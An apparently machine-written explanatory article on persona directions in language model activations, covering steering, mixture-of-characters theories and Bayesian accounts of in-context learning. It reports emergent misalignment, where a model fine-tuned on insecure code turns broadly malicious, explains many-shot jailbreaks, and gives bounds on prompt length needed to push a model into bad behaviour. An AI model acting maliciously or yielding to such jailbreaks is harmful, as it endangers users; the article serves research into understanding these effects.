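# Persona directions as a measure of the weight a language model gives to a character

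## Characters and directions inside a language model

A persona direction is a direction in a large language model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output) that is associated with a particular character or trait. The character might be a chatbot's default helpful assistant or a villain, and the trait might be flattery. Researchers find these directions by comparing the activations that different kinds of text produce. They then measure how far the model's activations lie along the direction and treat the result as a measure of how active the character is, or they push the activations along the direction and watch the character appear or fade. Much of the recent interest comes from a case in which a model fine-tuned on data that is bad in one narrow way becomes broadly malicious, and its activations along certain persona directions increase as it does.

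It is much less clear what the reading measures. The model may carry something like a weighted mixture of characters, with the reading giving the weight of one of them. The way these models produce text makes this a natural guess, but it may well be wrong.

### Predicting text and predicting speakers

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define such a model as a conditional probability distribution

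$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$$

where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the text so far, called the context, and $w_{n+1}$ is the next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. In pre-training, developers adjust the network's parameters until its predictions fit a vast body of human text as closely as possible. Nothing in this procedure mentions characters.

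Characters matter in predicting text because people wrote it, and what comes next depends on who is writing or speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To predict the next sentence well, a model has to draw on what David wants and what Linda does not know. Likewise, continuing a speech by Barack Obama well requires some model of him.

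This argument gives good reason to expect that a well-trained network carries information about the speaker somewhere in its computation, but no reason to expect a particular form. The information could be a list of characters, each with a probability, or a set of values for traits such as politeness or age.

The best-known early statement of the idea is *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus published in September 2022. Until then, writers on AI safety had mostly sorted future systems into agents that pursue goals on their own, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Janus argued that GPT is instead a simulator, and that the characters in its output are simulacra, which exist only while the simulator runs.

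Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can be described simply as an actor playing a role. When precision matters, they prefer to describe it as a superposition of simulacra, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far, because an actor knows in advance which role it is playing. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and has it reveal the answer, then regenerates that last reply. Sometimes the new reply names a different object that is also consistent with every earlier answer, because the model had never settled on one.

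This is close to giving each character a weight, but Shanahan and colleagues say they take no position on whether the network contains any explicit representation of the characters. Their distribution describes what the model would output over many runs. A direction is a feature of the model's activations, and it takes evidence to connect it to that distribution.

### How post-training picks out the Assistant

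After pre-training, a language model can continue documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers format a conversation as a script, with lines for a user and a character called the Assistant, and have the model write the Assistant's lines. Further training, called post-training, then adjusts the model's parameters so that those lines are helpful and accurate.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues formally describe this step as Bayesian updating. In their account, pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude, or manipulative. Each later training example counts as evidence about these hypotheses. If developers train on an input $x$ with the reply $y$, hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer $x$ with $y$ gain weight, and hypotheses that predict the opposite lose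 weight. The result is a posterior distribution, which is the distribution after updating on the evidence.

The model still has a distribution over characters, so the content of a particular conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues explain "many-shot jailbreaks" this way. The attacker fills the context with examples of the Assistant granting harmful requests, which together are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant grants every request.

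Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in all contexts, or that the model always stays in character. They also leave open how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant's traits explain.

Many observers moved towards this picture because of emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. Other groups have since reproduced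 it with other data, such as bad medical advice, and in reasoning models (*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, 2026).

According to the persona selection model, someone who slips security holes into code unasked is more likely than average to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Training on such code therefore shifts weight towards an Assistant of that kind. If the user asked for insecure code, writing it is not evidence of malice, and the shift does not occur.

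This explanation may be too flexible. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, one commenter objected that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but poorly trained, and that competent saboteurs are rare. Malice therefore remains unlikely even when someone writes insecure code, so the theory would also have seemed successful if the model had stayed benign. A reply defending the post said that the training examples look egregious because the vulnerabilities are inserted for no apparent reason. It also cited a clearer case, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The commenter agreed that the bird result is harder to explain away but did not concede the point about insecure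 code.

The objection is especially strong against explanations that use weights. Unless someone can state the prior and the strength of the evidence beforehand, saying "the malicious persona gained weight" may only redescribe the behaviour it should explain. A measurement taken inside the network, separately from the behaviour, could help the statement explain that behaviour.

### The residual stream

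The place where researchers usually take such measurements is the residual stream. The models in question are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token in the context, a transformer maintains a vector, which begins as an embedding (a fixed list of numbers belonging to that token). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how each layer reads this vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds its result back in. After layer $\ell$ the vector is therefore a plain sum,

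$$h_\ell = e + o_1 + o_2 + \cdots + o_\ell$$

where $e$ is the embedding and $o_i$ is the output of layer $i$. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, another linear map turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become the probabilities of the next token. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

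Each layer adds its output to the same vector, so that output stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it, and any later layer can read it. The vector's individual entries have no special role. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is one reason to look for directions instead of inspecting the entries one at a time.

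Elhage and colleagues leave aside the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream vector before each layer reads it. Because of this step, the layer responds to the vector's direction and hardly at all to its length.

### Two ways to obtain a direction

The simpler method is the difference of means. A researcher collects a set of texts $D_c$ that show the character and a comparison set $D_{c'}$ that do not, runs the model on both, and subtracts one average activation from the other. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give the formula as

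$$d_{c,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} a_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{c'}|}\sum_{x \in D_{c'}} a_\ell(x)$$

where $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ on the final token of text $x$.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the method on a large scale to three open-weight models. They wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and asked the model 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A second language model judged whether each response expressed the role, and Lu and colleagues discarded those that did not. They separated the responses in which the model fully took on the role from those in which it did so only partly, then averaged the activations over all response tokens within each group, so a single role could yield two vectors.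 The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the model answering as itself, minus the mean of the vectors from the fully adopted roles.

A direction obtained like this depends on both sets of texts. "Villain minus Assistant" and "villain minus saint" are different vectors, even if a paper labels both "villain". Anything else that separates the two sets, such as subject matter or sentence length, also ends up in the direction. Lu and colleagues reduce this risk by asking the same questions for both sets.

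The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of the language model out of a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j \, u_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $u_j$ is a fixed direction (the decoder vector), and $f_j$ is the strength of its contribution, which is zero for nearly all $j$ on any given token. Each unit $j$ is called a latent, or feature. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. The training does not specify which concepts the latents should represent. Researchers name a latent afterwards, largely by reading the texts on which it is most active, which is how they named the "toxic persona" latent.

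The strength $f_j$ differs from the component of $h$ along $u_j$ because the autoencoder computes $f_j$ with separate reading weights and a cut-off. A latent can therefore be exactly zero while the activation still has a sizeable component along its decoder vector. If one paper reports that a persona feature became more active and another reports that the projection on a persona direction rose, their measurements are related but different.

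### Projection and steering in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries. Two villain texts produce the activations (4, 4) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 3). Two Assistant texts produce (1, 0) and (3, −2), with mean (2, −1). The difference of means is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the villain direction, the unit vector $v$ = (0.6, 0.8).

The projection of an activation $h$ on $v$ is the dot product $h \cdot v$, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The villain mean has projection 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4, and the Assistant mean has projection 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A new text with activation (2, 1) has projection 2.0, which is between the two means and closer to the Assistant's.

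Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h + m v$. With $m = 2$, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.2, 2.6), and its projection onto $v$ rises from 2.0 to 4.0. The component at right angles to $v$ does not change.

| Activation | Projection on $v$ | Component at right angles to $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the new text | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| (0, 2.5), some other text | 2.0 | −1.5 |
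| (3.2, 2.6), the new text after steering | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| (4, 2), the new text with its whole vector doubled | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In a real model, the same arithmetic runs over thousands of entries, usually at every token. Both Lu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues set the size of the push relative to the typical length of an activation at the chosen layer, because a push of 2 is large when activations have a length of about 3 but small when they have a length of about 300.

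The first two rows of the table are different activations with the same projection, which is possible because a projection discards everything at right angles to the direction. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the roles of angel and demon lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but a model prompted to play the demon gives harmful answers more often.

The last two rows both double the projection, but they should not have the same effect. The last row doubles the entire vector, and the normalisation step in a real transformer would largely cancel that before the next layer. Steering, in the row above it, changes the vector's orientation, which can affect what the next layer computes.

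Whether the projection has "doubled" depends on where the zero is placed. Steering raised it from 2.0 to 4.0. Measured from the average Assistant text, at 0.4, the rise is from 1.6 to 3.6, a factor of 2.25. Measured from the midpoint between the two groups, at 2.9, the rise is from −0.9 to 1.1, which no factor describes sensibly. The projection also has no upper limit (a large enough push will take it to 40 or 400), whereas one character's share of a mixture must lie between zero and one. The projection therefore cannot itself be such a share, though some function might convert one into the other, and a doubled projection need not mean a doubled share.

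## What a mixture weight is and what would show that a network has one

A character's share of a mixture has an exact definition, which does not mention activations at all. Suppose there are several characters, and each would write text according to its own probability distribution $p_k$. Someone picks a character at random, choosing character $k$ with probability $w_k$, and that character writes the whole text. The probability of a text $x$ followed by a text $y$ is then the sum of $w_k\,p_k(x)\,p_k(y \mid x)$ over all the characters. Dividing by the probability of $x$ gives

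$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, p_k(y \mid x), \qquad w_k(x) = \frac{w_k\, p_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the context and $y$ is a possible continuation. The distributions $p_k$ are the components of the mixture, and $p_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that character $k$ would continue $x$ with $y$. The term $p_k(x)$ is the probability that character $k$ would have written the context, and it makes the weights depend on the context. In a chat, the context includes the user's lines, which shift the weights only if the components assign them different probabilities.

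### Prior weight, posterior weight and share of answers

How strongly a model is running a villain could mean the prior weight $w_k$, which the villain has before any text arrives, the posterior weight $w_k(x)$, which it has in a particular context, or the share of sampled answers that show villainous behaviour. An experimenter can directly count only the share of answers.

The share of answers that match a character can be far from that character's posterior weight. Suppose the villain has a posterior weight of 0.2 and would answer a question harmfully half the time, while the Assistant would do so 2% of the time. Then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 11.6% of answers are harmful. If the question is what the capital of France is, and both characters say Paris, the villain still has a weight of 0.2, but this has no effect on the answers. Bigelow and colleagues set the probability of a persona-matching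 answer equal to the posterior weight, which is correct only if the persona always gives that answer and the alternative never does.

The posterior weight can change quickly. Suppose a second character starts with a weight of 1%, against 99% for the Assistant, and each sentence in the context is twice as likely under the second character as under the Assistant. Each sentence then doubles the odds of the second character.

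| Sentences | Odds | Log-odds | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | −4.60 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 : 99 | −2.52 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 : 99 | −1.13 | 24% |
| 6 | 64 : 99 | −0.44 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 : 99 | 0.26 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 : 99 | 2.34 | 91% |

The second character passes even odds at the seventh sentence. That sentence adds 17 percentage points to its weight, whereas the first added only one. On the log-odds scale every sentence adds the same amount, log 2 or about 0.69. In general,

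$$\log\frac{w_2(x)}{w_1(x)} = \log\frac{w_2}{w_1} + \sum_t \log\frac{p_2(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_1(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

where $x_t$ is the $t$-th sentence and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio. The formula follows from the definition of $w_k(x)$, because both weights have the same denominator and it cancels. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves the same identity for a monitor that tracks whether a model's reasoning is reliable, and adds a version in which the hidden state can change along the way. That version adjusts the odds before each new piece of evidence, often shrinking them. If one character can hand over to another in the middle of a conversation, old evidence should likewise count for less.

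### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The theory that language models carry out this calculation comes from work on in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with the first Bayesian account of this ability, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

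Xie and colleagues assume that every pre-training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", and that the concept determines a hidden Markov model (a simple random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step) which generates the text. A network that fits such data exactly must predict by averaging over concepts, weighting each by its posterior. After $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept $\theta$ relative to the right one $\theta^*$ includes the factor

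$$\exp\big(n\, r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, the factor shrinks exponentially and the right concept dominates. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens when the concepts differ enough that the evidence within each example outweighs an error. The error arises because a prompt strings together unrelated examples, which ordinary documents rarely do.

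They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial data from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. It stayed flat when the training data came from a single concept, and the networks failed on prompts from concepts outside the training set. This is good evidence that a mixture in the data can produce in-context learning, but weaker evidence that networks perform the inference exactly. In one setting, an LSTM, an older type of network, fitted held-out data slightly worse than a 16-layer transformer did (a loss of 1.35 against 1.33), yet it scored 96% on the in-context task against the transformer's 85%. So a close fit to the mixture does not determine how well a network infers the concept. The theory also covers only predictions and does not identify any quantity inside the network that holds the posterior.

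### Splitting a model into good and bad components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply the same arithmetic to good and bad behaviour. They give each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and split the model's distribution over text into an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

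They assume that $\alpha$ is above zero, and that after any prompt the average score of $P_-$ is no higher than some negative number $\gamma$. They also assume that the components stay distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence written by $P_-$ adds more than $\beta$ to the log-likelihood ratio on average, however long the text already is. From this they prove that some prompt of length

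$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. With the numbers from the example above ($\alpha$ = 0.01, $\beta$ = log 2), the first term comes to 6.6 sentences, which agrees with the table. The other terms cover the distance from even odds to near-certainty, and with $\epsilon$ = 0.1 the total is about 12. Because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about ten sentences. In a conversation the attacker needs more text, since the model's well-behaved replies are evidence for the other component.

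Real models may not meet the assumptions. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract a model's true components. In their experiments, they used a stand-in for $P_-$, a copy of the chat model Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to be disagreeable. When they fed text from this copy to the original model, the original's distribution converged towards the copy's within a few sentences, roughly in line with their fitted curve.

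The estimated values are odd, though. For this pair of models $\beta$ was about 20, so an average sentence multiplies the odds by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Across the behaviours tested, $\log(1/\alpha)$ lay between 18 and 30, which puts the prior weight of the bad component between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. One sentence is very unlikely to carry so much evidence about agreeableness. The estimate probably reflects every difference in wording between the two networks. The experiment shows that bad text in the context can make a chat model more likely to produce bad text, but it does not measure the weight of a disagreeable character.

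### Why some decomposition always exists

Wolf and colleagues justify their split by noting that a language model's distribution can always be written as a mixture, for instance with one component for each source of training text. They are right, and this is a serious problem for anyone who presents "the model is a mixture of characters" as a discovery.

If every text is classed as either rude or polite, any probability distribution over texts is a mixture of a component that produces only rude texts and one that produces only polite texts. The weight of the rude component is the probability of a rude text. This is true of a language model, but also of a printed table of sentences and their probabilities. *Nonparametric Statistical Inference and Imputation for Incomplete Categorical Data* (2017) cites a more general proof that any joint distribution over several categorical variables is a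 finite mixture of components in which the variables are independent. The tokens of a fixed-length text are such variables, so one can always describe a model's distribution over these texts as a mixture of components that choose each token independently of the others, even though such components are nothing like characters in the ordinary sense.

Specifying the villain in advance does not settle its weight either. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, consider a mixture $F = (1-\kappa)G + \kappa H$ in which $F$ and $H$ are known and $G$ is not. For any $\delta$ between 0 and $\kappa$, the same $F$ is also a mixture with the smaller weight $\kappa - \delta$ on $H$, provided that the other component becomes

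$$G' = \frac{(1-\kappa)\,G + \delta H}{1-\kappa+\delta}$$

In other words, the description of the Assistant now includes some of the villain's text. Suppose the villain gives a harmful answer 80% of the time, the Assistant does so 10% of the time, and the villain's weight is 0.3. The model then gives harmful answers 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of the time. The rate would also be 31% if the villain's weight were 0.1 and the Assistant were harmful 25.6% of the time, or if the villain's weight were 0.39 and the Assistant were never harmful. Any villain weight from zero to 0.39 can produce the same rate, given a suitable rate for the Assistant.

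The usual remedy is to assume that the unknown component is not itself a mixture containing the known one, a condition called irreducibility. This assumption selects the largest weight that fits, here 0.39, which is too high if the Assistant itself is sometimes harmful. Observing the model in a second context may not help. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) gives an example with two observed mixtures of the same two components, in which a one-sided form of the condition still allows a range of decompositions.

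Longer samples help. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) note in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that a single prediction cannot identify the distribution over hidden causes behind it, but whole sequences of samples can. A fair coin and a coin picked at random from a two-headed and a two-tailed one give the same chances on the first toss, but they are easy to tell apart after ten tosses. Similarly, a model that picks one character for a whole conversation and a model that picks a new character for every reply can give the same chances for the first reply.

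The claim that a model mixes characters is therefore meaningful only if researchers fix the components beforehand. They might record the model's reply probabilities under a prompt that puts it fully in the villain's role and under another that puts it fully in the Assistant's, then measure them in contexts in between. In the example, fixing both components leaves 0.3 as the only possible weight. A single yes-or-no question still can't test the claim, because some weight fits any rate of harmful answers between 10% and 80%. With a thousand possible replies, the same weight has to fit a thousand probabilities, and it can easily fail to.

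### Five tests for an internal quantity

A transformer can contain a mixture weight. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes, on paper, a seven-layer transformer that tries several tasks on each example in the prompt, records which ones reproduce the example's answer, and weights each task's prediction by its average score over the examples. The paper notes that this construction does not show that training would find such a network. To find out whether a trained model has something similar, researchers need components fixed in advance, a measured quantity such as a projection, and a rule for converting that quantity into a weight. They can then run five tests.

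Weights must sum to one, so if the villain's weight rises by 0.2, the other characters must lose 0.2 between them. A researcher can make any set of positive numbers sum to one by dividing each by the total, so the rule for converting readings into weights has to be set in one group of contexts and still give a sum of one in another. If the readings for a villain and a pirate rise together and no other reading falls, the readings are not shares. They could still measure traits, since one character can be both a villain and a pirate. An incomplete list of characters can also make the test fail, but only by making the sum less than one.

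Under Bayes' theorem, evidence must change the log-odds by the log-likelihood ratio. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) applies a version of this test to the output probabilities of pre-trained models. In one example, the model gives probabilities that a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, before and after the speaker mentions a preference for "social observers". The observed update is the change in log-odds, and the expected update is the log-likelihood ratio, calculated from the probabilities the model gives that remark after each author's name. Over 6,460 such comparisons per model, the correlation between the two updates ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 in the models tabulated, and was generally higher in larger models. However, the slope of observed against expected updates was only 0.30 to 0.48, where exact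 updating would give 1, so the models usually updated in the right direction but by less than half the correct amount.

Imran and colleagues do not know why, and they tested only models without post-training, up to about 14 billion parameters. If an internal reading behaved the same way, it could still be the log-odds on a compressed scale, or the model might be discounting evidence. If two sentences with equal likelihood ratios moved the reading by very different amounts, the reading would not be tracking the log-odds at all.

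There is a related check that requires no likelihoods. In a true mixture, a model's own output cannot on average be evidence for any character:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, w_k(x, y) = w_k(x)$$

This holds because $w_k(x,y)$, the weight after the continuation $y$, equals $w_k(x)\,p_k(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x)$. A researcher can test it by letting the model continue a conversation many times, writing the user's lines as well, and comparing the average reading at the end with the reading at the start. Falck and colleagues tested the corresponding property of predictions (the martingale property) in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using three artificial tasks in which the order of the data should not matter. The property held over short runs, but the predictions drifted over longer runs in some settings, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. These models are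 now several generations old, and their tasks involved no characters. If a persona reading drifted in the same way, for example if the villain's reading rose on average over self-generated conversations, it could not be an exact posterior weight.

In a mixture, the output probabilities must interpolate linearly between those of the components. Suppose that the Assistant gives a helpful, neutral or harmful reply with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and the villain does so with probabilities 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. At equal weights, the model must give these replies with probabilities 0.475, 0.20 and 0.325, each halfway between the two characters' values. If the weight calculated from the harmful reply is 0.5 and the weight calculated from the helpful reply is 0.7, no mixture of these two components fits. The model may be using a third character or combining the two by some other rule, such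 as a blend, which averages log-probabilities and, at equal weights, would raise the probability of the neutral reply to about 0.26.

To study how output probabilities divide between tasks, Xiong and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 on prompts that each contained examples of a single task, such as returning the second character of a string. Then they gave it prompts that mixed two tasks. The output probabilities closely followed the proportions of examples in the prompt, so an even split gave roughly even probabilities. Much larger pre-trained models also spread their probability over several tasks, but with biases. Given equal numbers of examples, Llama-3 70B gave more probability to sums written in digits, and Qwen-1.5 72B gave more to sums written in English words.

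The small model's result fits poorly with how evidence should accumulate, although it looks like a mixture weight. Suppose a prompt has 12 examples of one task and 8 of another, and each example is ten times more likely under its own task than under the other. The posterior odds are then 10,000 to 1, so the first task should receive nearly all the probability, not 60%. Strictly, the formula gives no prediction here, because these tasks allow only one answer and a mixed prompt is therefore impossible under either of them. A network can therefore divide its output in sensible proportions without those proportions being posterior weights for a single hidden task.

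The components must also stay the same when the weights change. Psychologists have a test for this that does not require knowing the components. In the example with three replies, the neutral reply has probability 0.20 under both characters, so it keeps that probability at every weight. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023), in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, describe how to test for such fixed points in people's response times. If people switch between a fast and a slow strategy, and an experiment changes only how often they use each, the response-time curves from all conditions must cross at the same point. Researchers estimate a curve for each condition, find where each pair crosses, and test whether the crossings agree. This is easier in one respect with a language model, because researchers can read next-token probabilities directly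 instead of estimating them from samples.

The fixed-point test can fail because the components change. *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks* reports simulations in which whole distributions shifted instead of mixing, and the method found evidence against a fixed point when the shifts were large enough. The equivalent in a language model would be a villain that becomes crueller as its reading rises, whereas a mixture requires the same villain to appear more often. A third character would also make the test fail, because all conditions share a crossing point only when there are two components.

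Finally, setting the quantity must change the mixture. If a reading of 3 corresponds to a villain weight of 0.6, then steering the activations until the reading is 3 should produce the outputs of a mixture with weight 0.6 and change nothing else about the text. If the outputs stay the same, the reading is probably a by-product, and the weight, if the network has one, is set by something else. If the villain appears but the grammar gets worse, the intervention has changed more than the weight.

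The effect of an intervention also depends on which weight it sets. Changing the prior, which is how Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering, adds a constant to the log-odds, and the context can still outweigh it. In the earlier example, raising the second character's prior odds eightfold would bring it past even odds at the fourth sentence instead of the seventh. Fixing the posterior weight would instead hold it at the chosen value however many sentences followed.

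## The view that activation measures the log-odds of a character

Evidence for a character adds to its log-odds, and steering adds to the projection on a persona direction. The simplest way to connect the two is to suppose that the projection is the log-odds, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. Any projection value would then correspond to some log-odds, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

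Bigelow and colleagues develop this idea in a paper posted in November 2025 and published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They derive a formula for the combined effect of steering and in-context examples, and it fits their measurements very closely.

### From a linear representation to log-odds

The derivation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation $v$ is a sum of concept directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a number $\beta_i$ for how strongly the concept is present:

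$$v = \sum_i \beta_i\, d_i$$

Bigelow and colleagues assume that different directions are nearly at right angles, so that the dot product of any two is close to zero. They also assume that a logistic classifier, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, can read the probability of a concept $c$ from the activation:

$$p(c \mid v) = \sigma(w \cdot v + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The paper's own equations switch between two sign conventions. With this definition of $\sigma$, positive log-odds always favour the character.

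Taking the log-odds undoes $\sigma$ and leaves $w \cdot v + b$. If the concepts do not interfere with one another, the best weights point along the concept's own direction, so $w = k\,d_c$ for some number $k$. The dot products with all the other directions vanish, and

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid v)}{1 - p(c \mid v)} = a\,\beta_c + b, \qquad a = k\,\lVert d_c \rVert^2$$

The projection of $v$ on the direction is $\beta_c$ times the length of $d_c$, so the log-odds are a linear function of the projection. Steering replaces $v$ with $v + m\,d_c$, which raises $\beta_c$ by $m$ and the log-odds by $a\,m$, whatever the text. Bigelow and colleagues call this a change of prior because a new prior would also add the same amount in every context. But the algebra is also consistent with a change in evidence, since adding the same sentence of evidence to every conversation could change the log-odds by a constant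 too.

For the effect of context, they consider $N$ examples in which the model has already answered as the character would. Every example fits $c$ and counts against its complement $c'$, which is everything other than $c$. If all examples counted equally, the log-likelihood ratio would grow in proportion to $N$. However, earlier work on long prompts found that a model's loss on the $n$-th example falls roughly as a power of $n$. Bigelow and colleagues therefore discount later examples by $n^{-\alpha}$, and the sum of $N$ such terms is roughly proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$. The complete formula is

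$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $o$ is the odds of $c$ against $c'$, $b$ now stands for the prior log-odds, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. With $\alpha = 0$ every example adds the same amount. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it takes four times as many examples to get twice the evidence.

The discount was measured in language models rather than derived from Bayes' theorem, but exact Bayesian updating could produce something similar, because $c'$ is a mixture of characters. Suppose that $c$ always gives the matching answer, that 99% of $c'$ is characters who give it 10% of the time, and that the other 1% is near-villains who give it 80% of the time. The first matching answer adds 2.2 to the log-odds of $c$. After three matching answers, near-villains hold most of the remaining weight in $c'$, so the fourth adds only 0.4.

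### The crossover point

The character reaches even odds when $\log o = 0$, which happens after

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

examples. Take $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, $N^*$ is 6² = 36. Steering towards the character with $m = 1$ lowers it to 4² = 16, and steering away with $m = -1$ raises it to 8² = 64. The table gives the log-odds, with the probability of the character in brackets.

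| Examples | $m = -1$ | $m = 0$ | $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 (0.03%) | −6 (0.25%) | −4 (1.8%) |
| 16 | −4 (1.8%) | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) |
| 36 | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) |
| 64 | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) | 4 (98%) |

One unit of steering always adds 2 to the log-odds. With no examples, that raises the character's probability from 0.25% to 1.8%, which a user would hardly notice, but with 36 examples it raises it from 50% to 88%. If the formula is right, a model can look safe over a wide range of contexts and then change abruptly, and a developer who knows the four constants can predict where. The crossover formula applies only while $a\,m + b$ is negative. In this example, $a\,m + b$ reaches zero at $m = 3$, where the character has even odds with no examples.

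### The fit to the model's answers

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 questions, one set each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would make a certain statement. The answer that matches the persona is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so a model can't match the persona by agreeing with everything.

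Each context contained between 0 and 128 earlier questions, answered as the persona would answer them. Bigelow and colleagues steered the model at one layer along a difference-of-means vector while it processed the context and a new question, then measured the probability of the answer matching the persona. They averaged this probability over 100 random contexts for each combination of 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths, and fitted the four constants to the resulting 725 averages per dataset.

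To test the predictions, they repeated the fit ten times, each time leaving out two or three neighbouring steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their main model, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five datasets, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97.

| Model or task | Correlation, all probabilities | Correlation, crossover points |
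|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |
| Traits the model already favours, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | – |
| Sentiment labels with permuted meanings | 0.96 | – |

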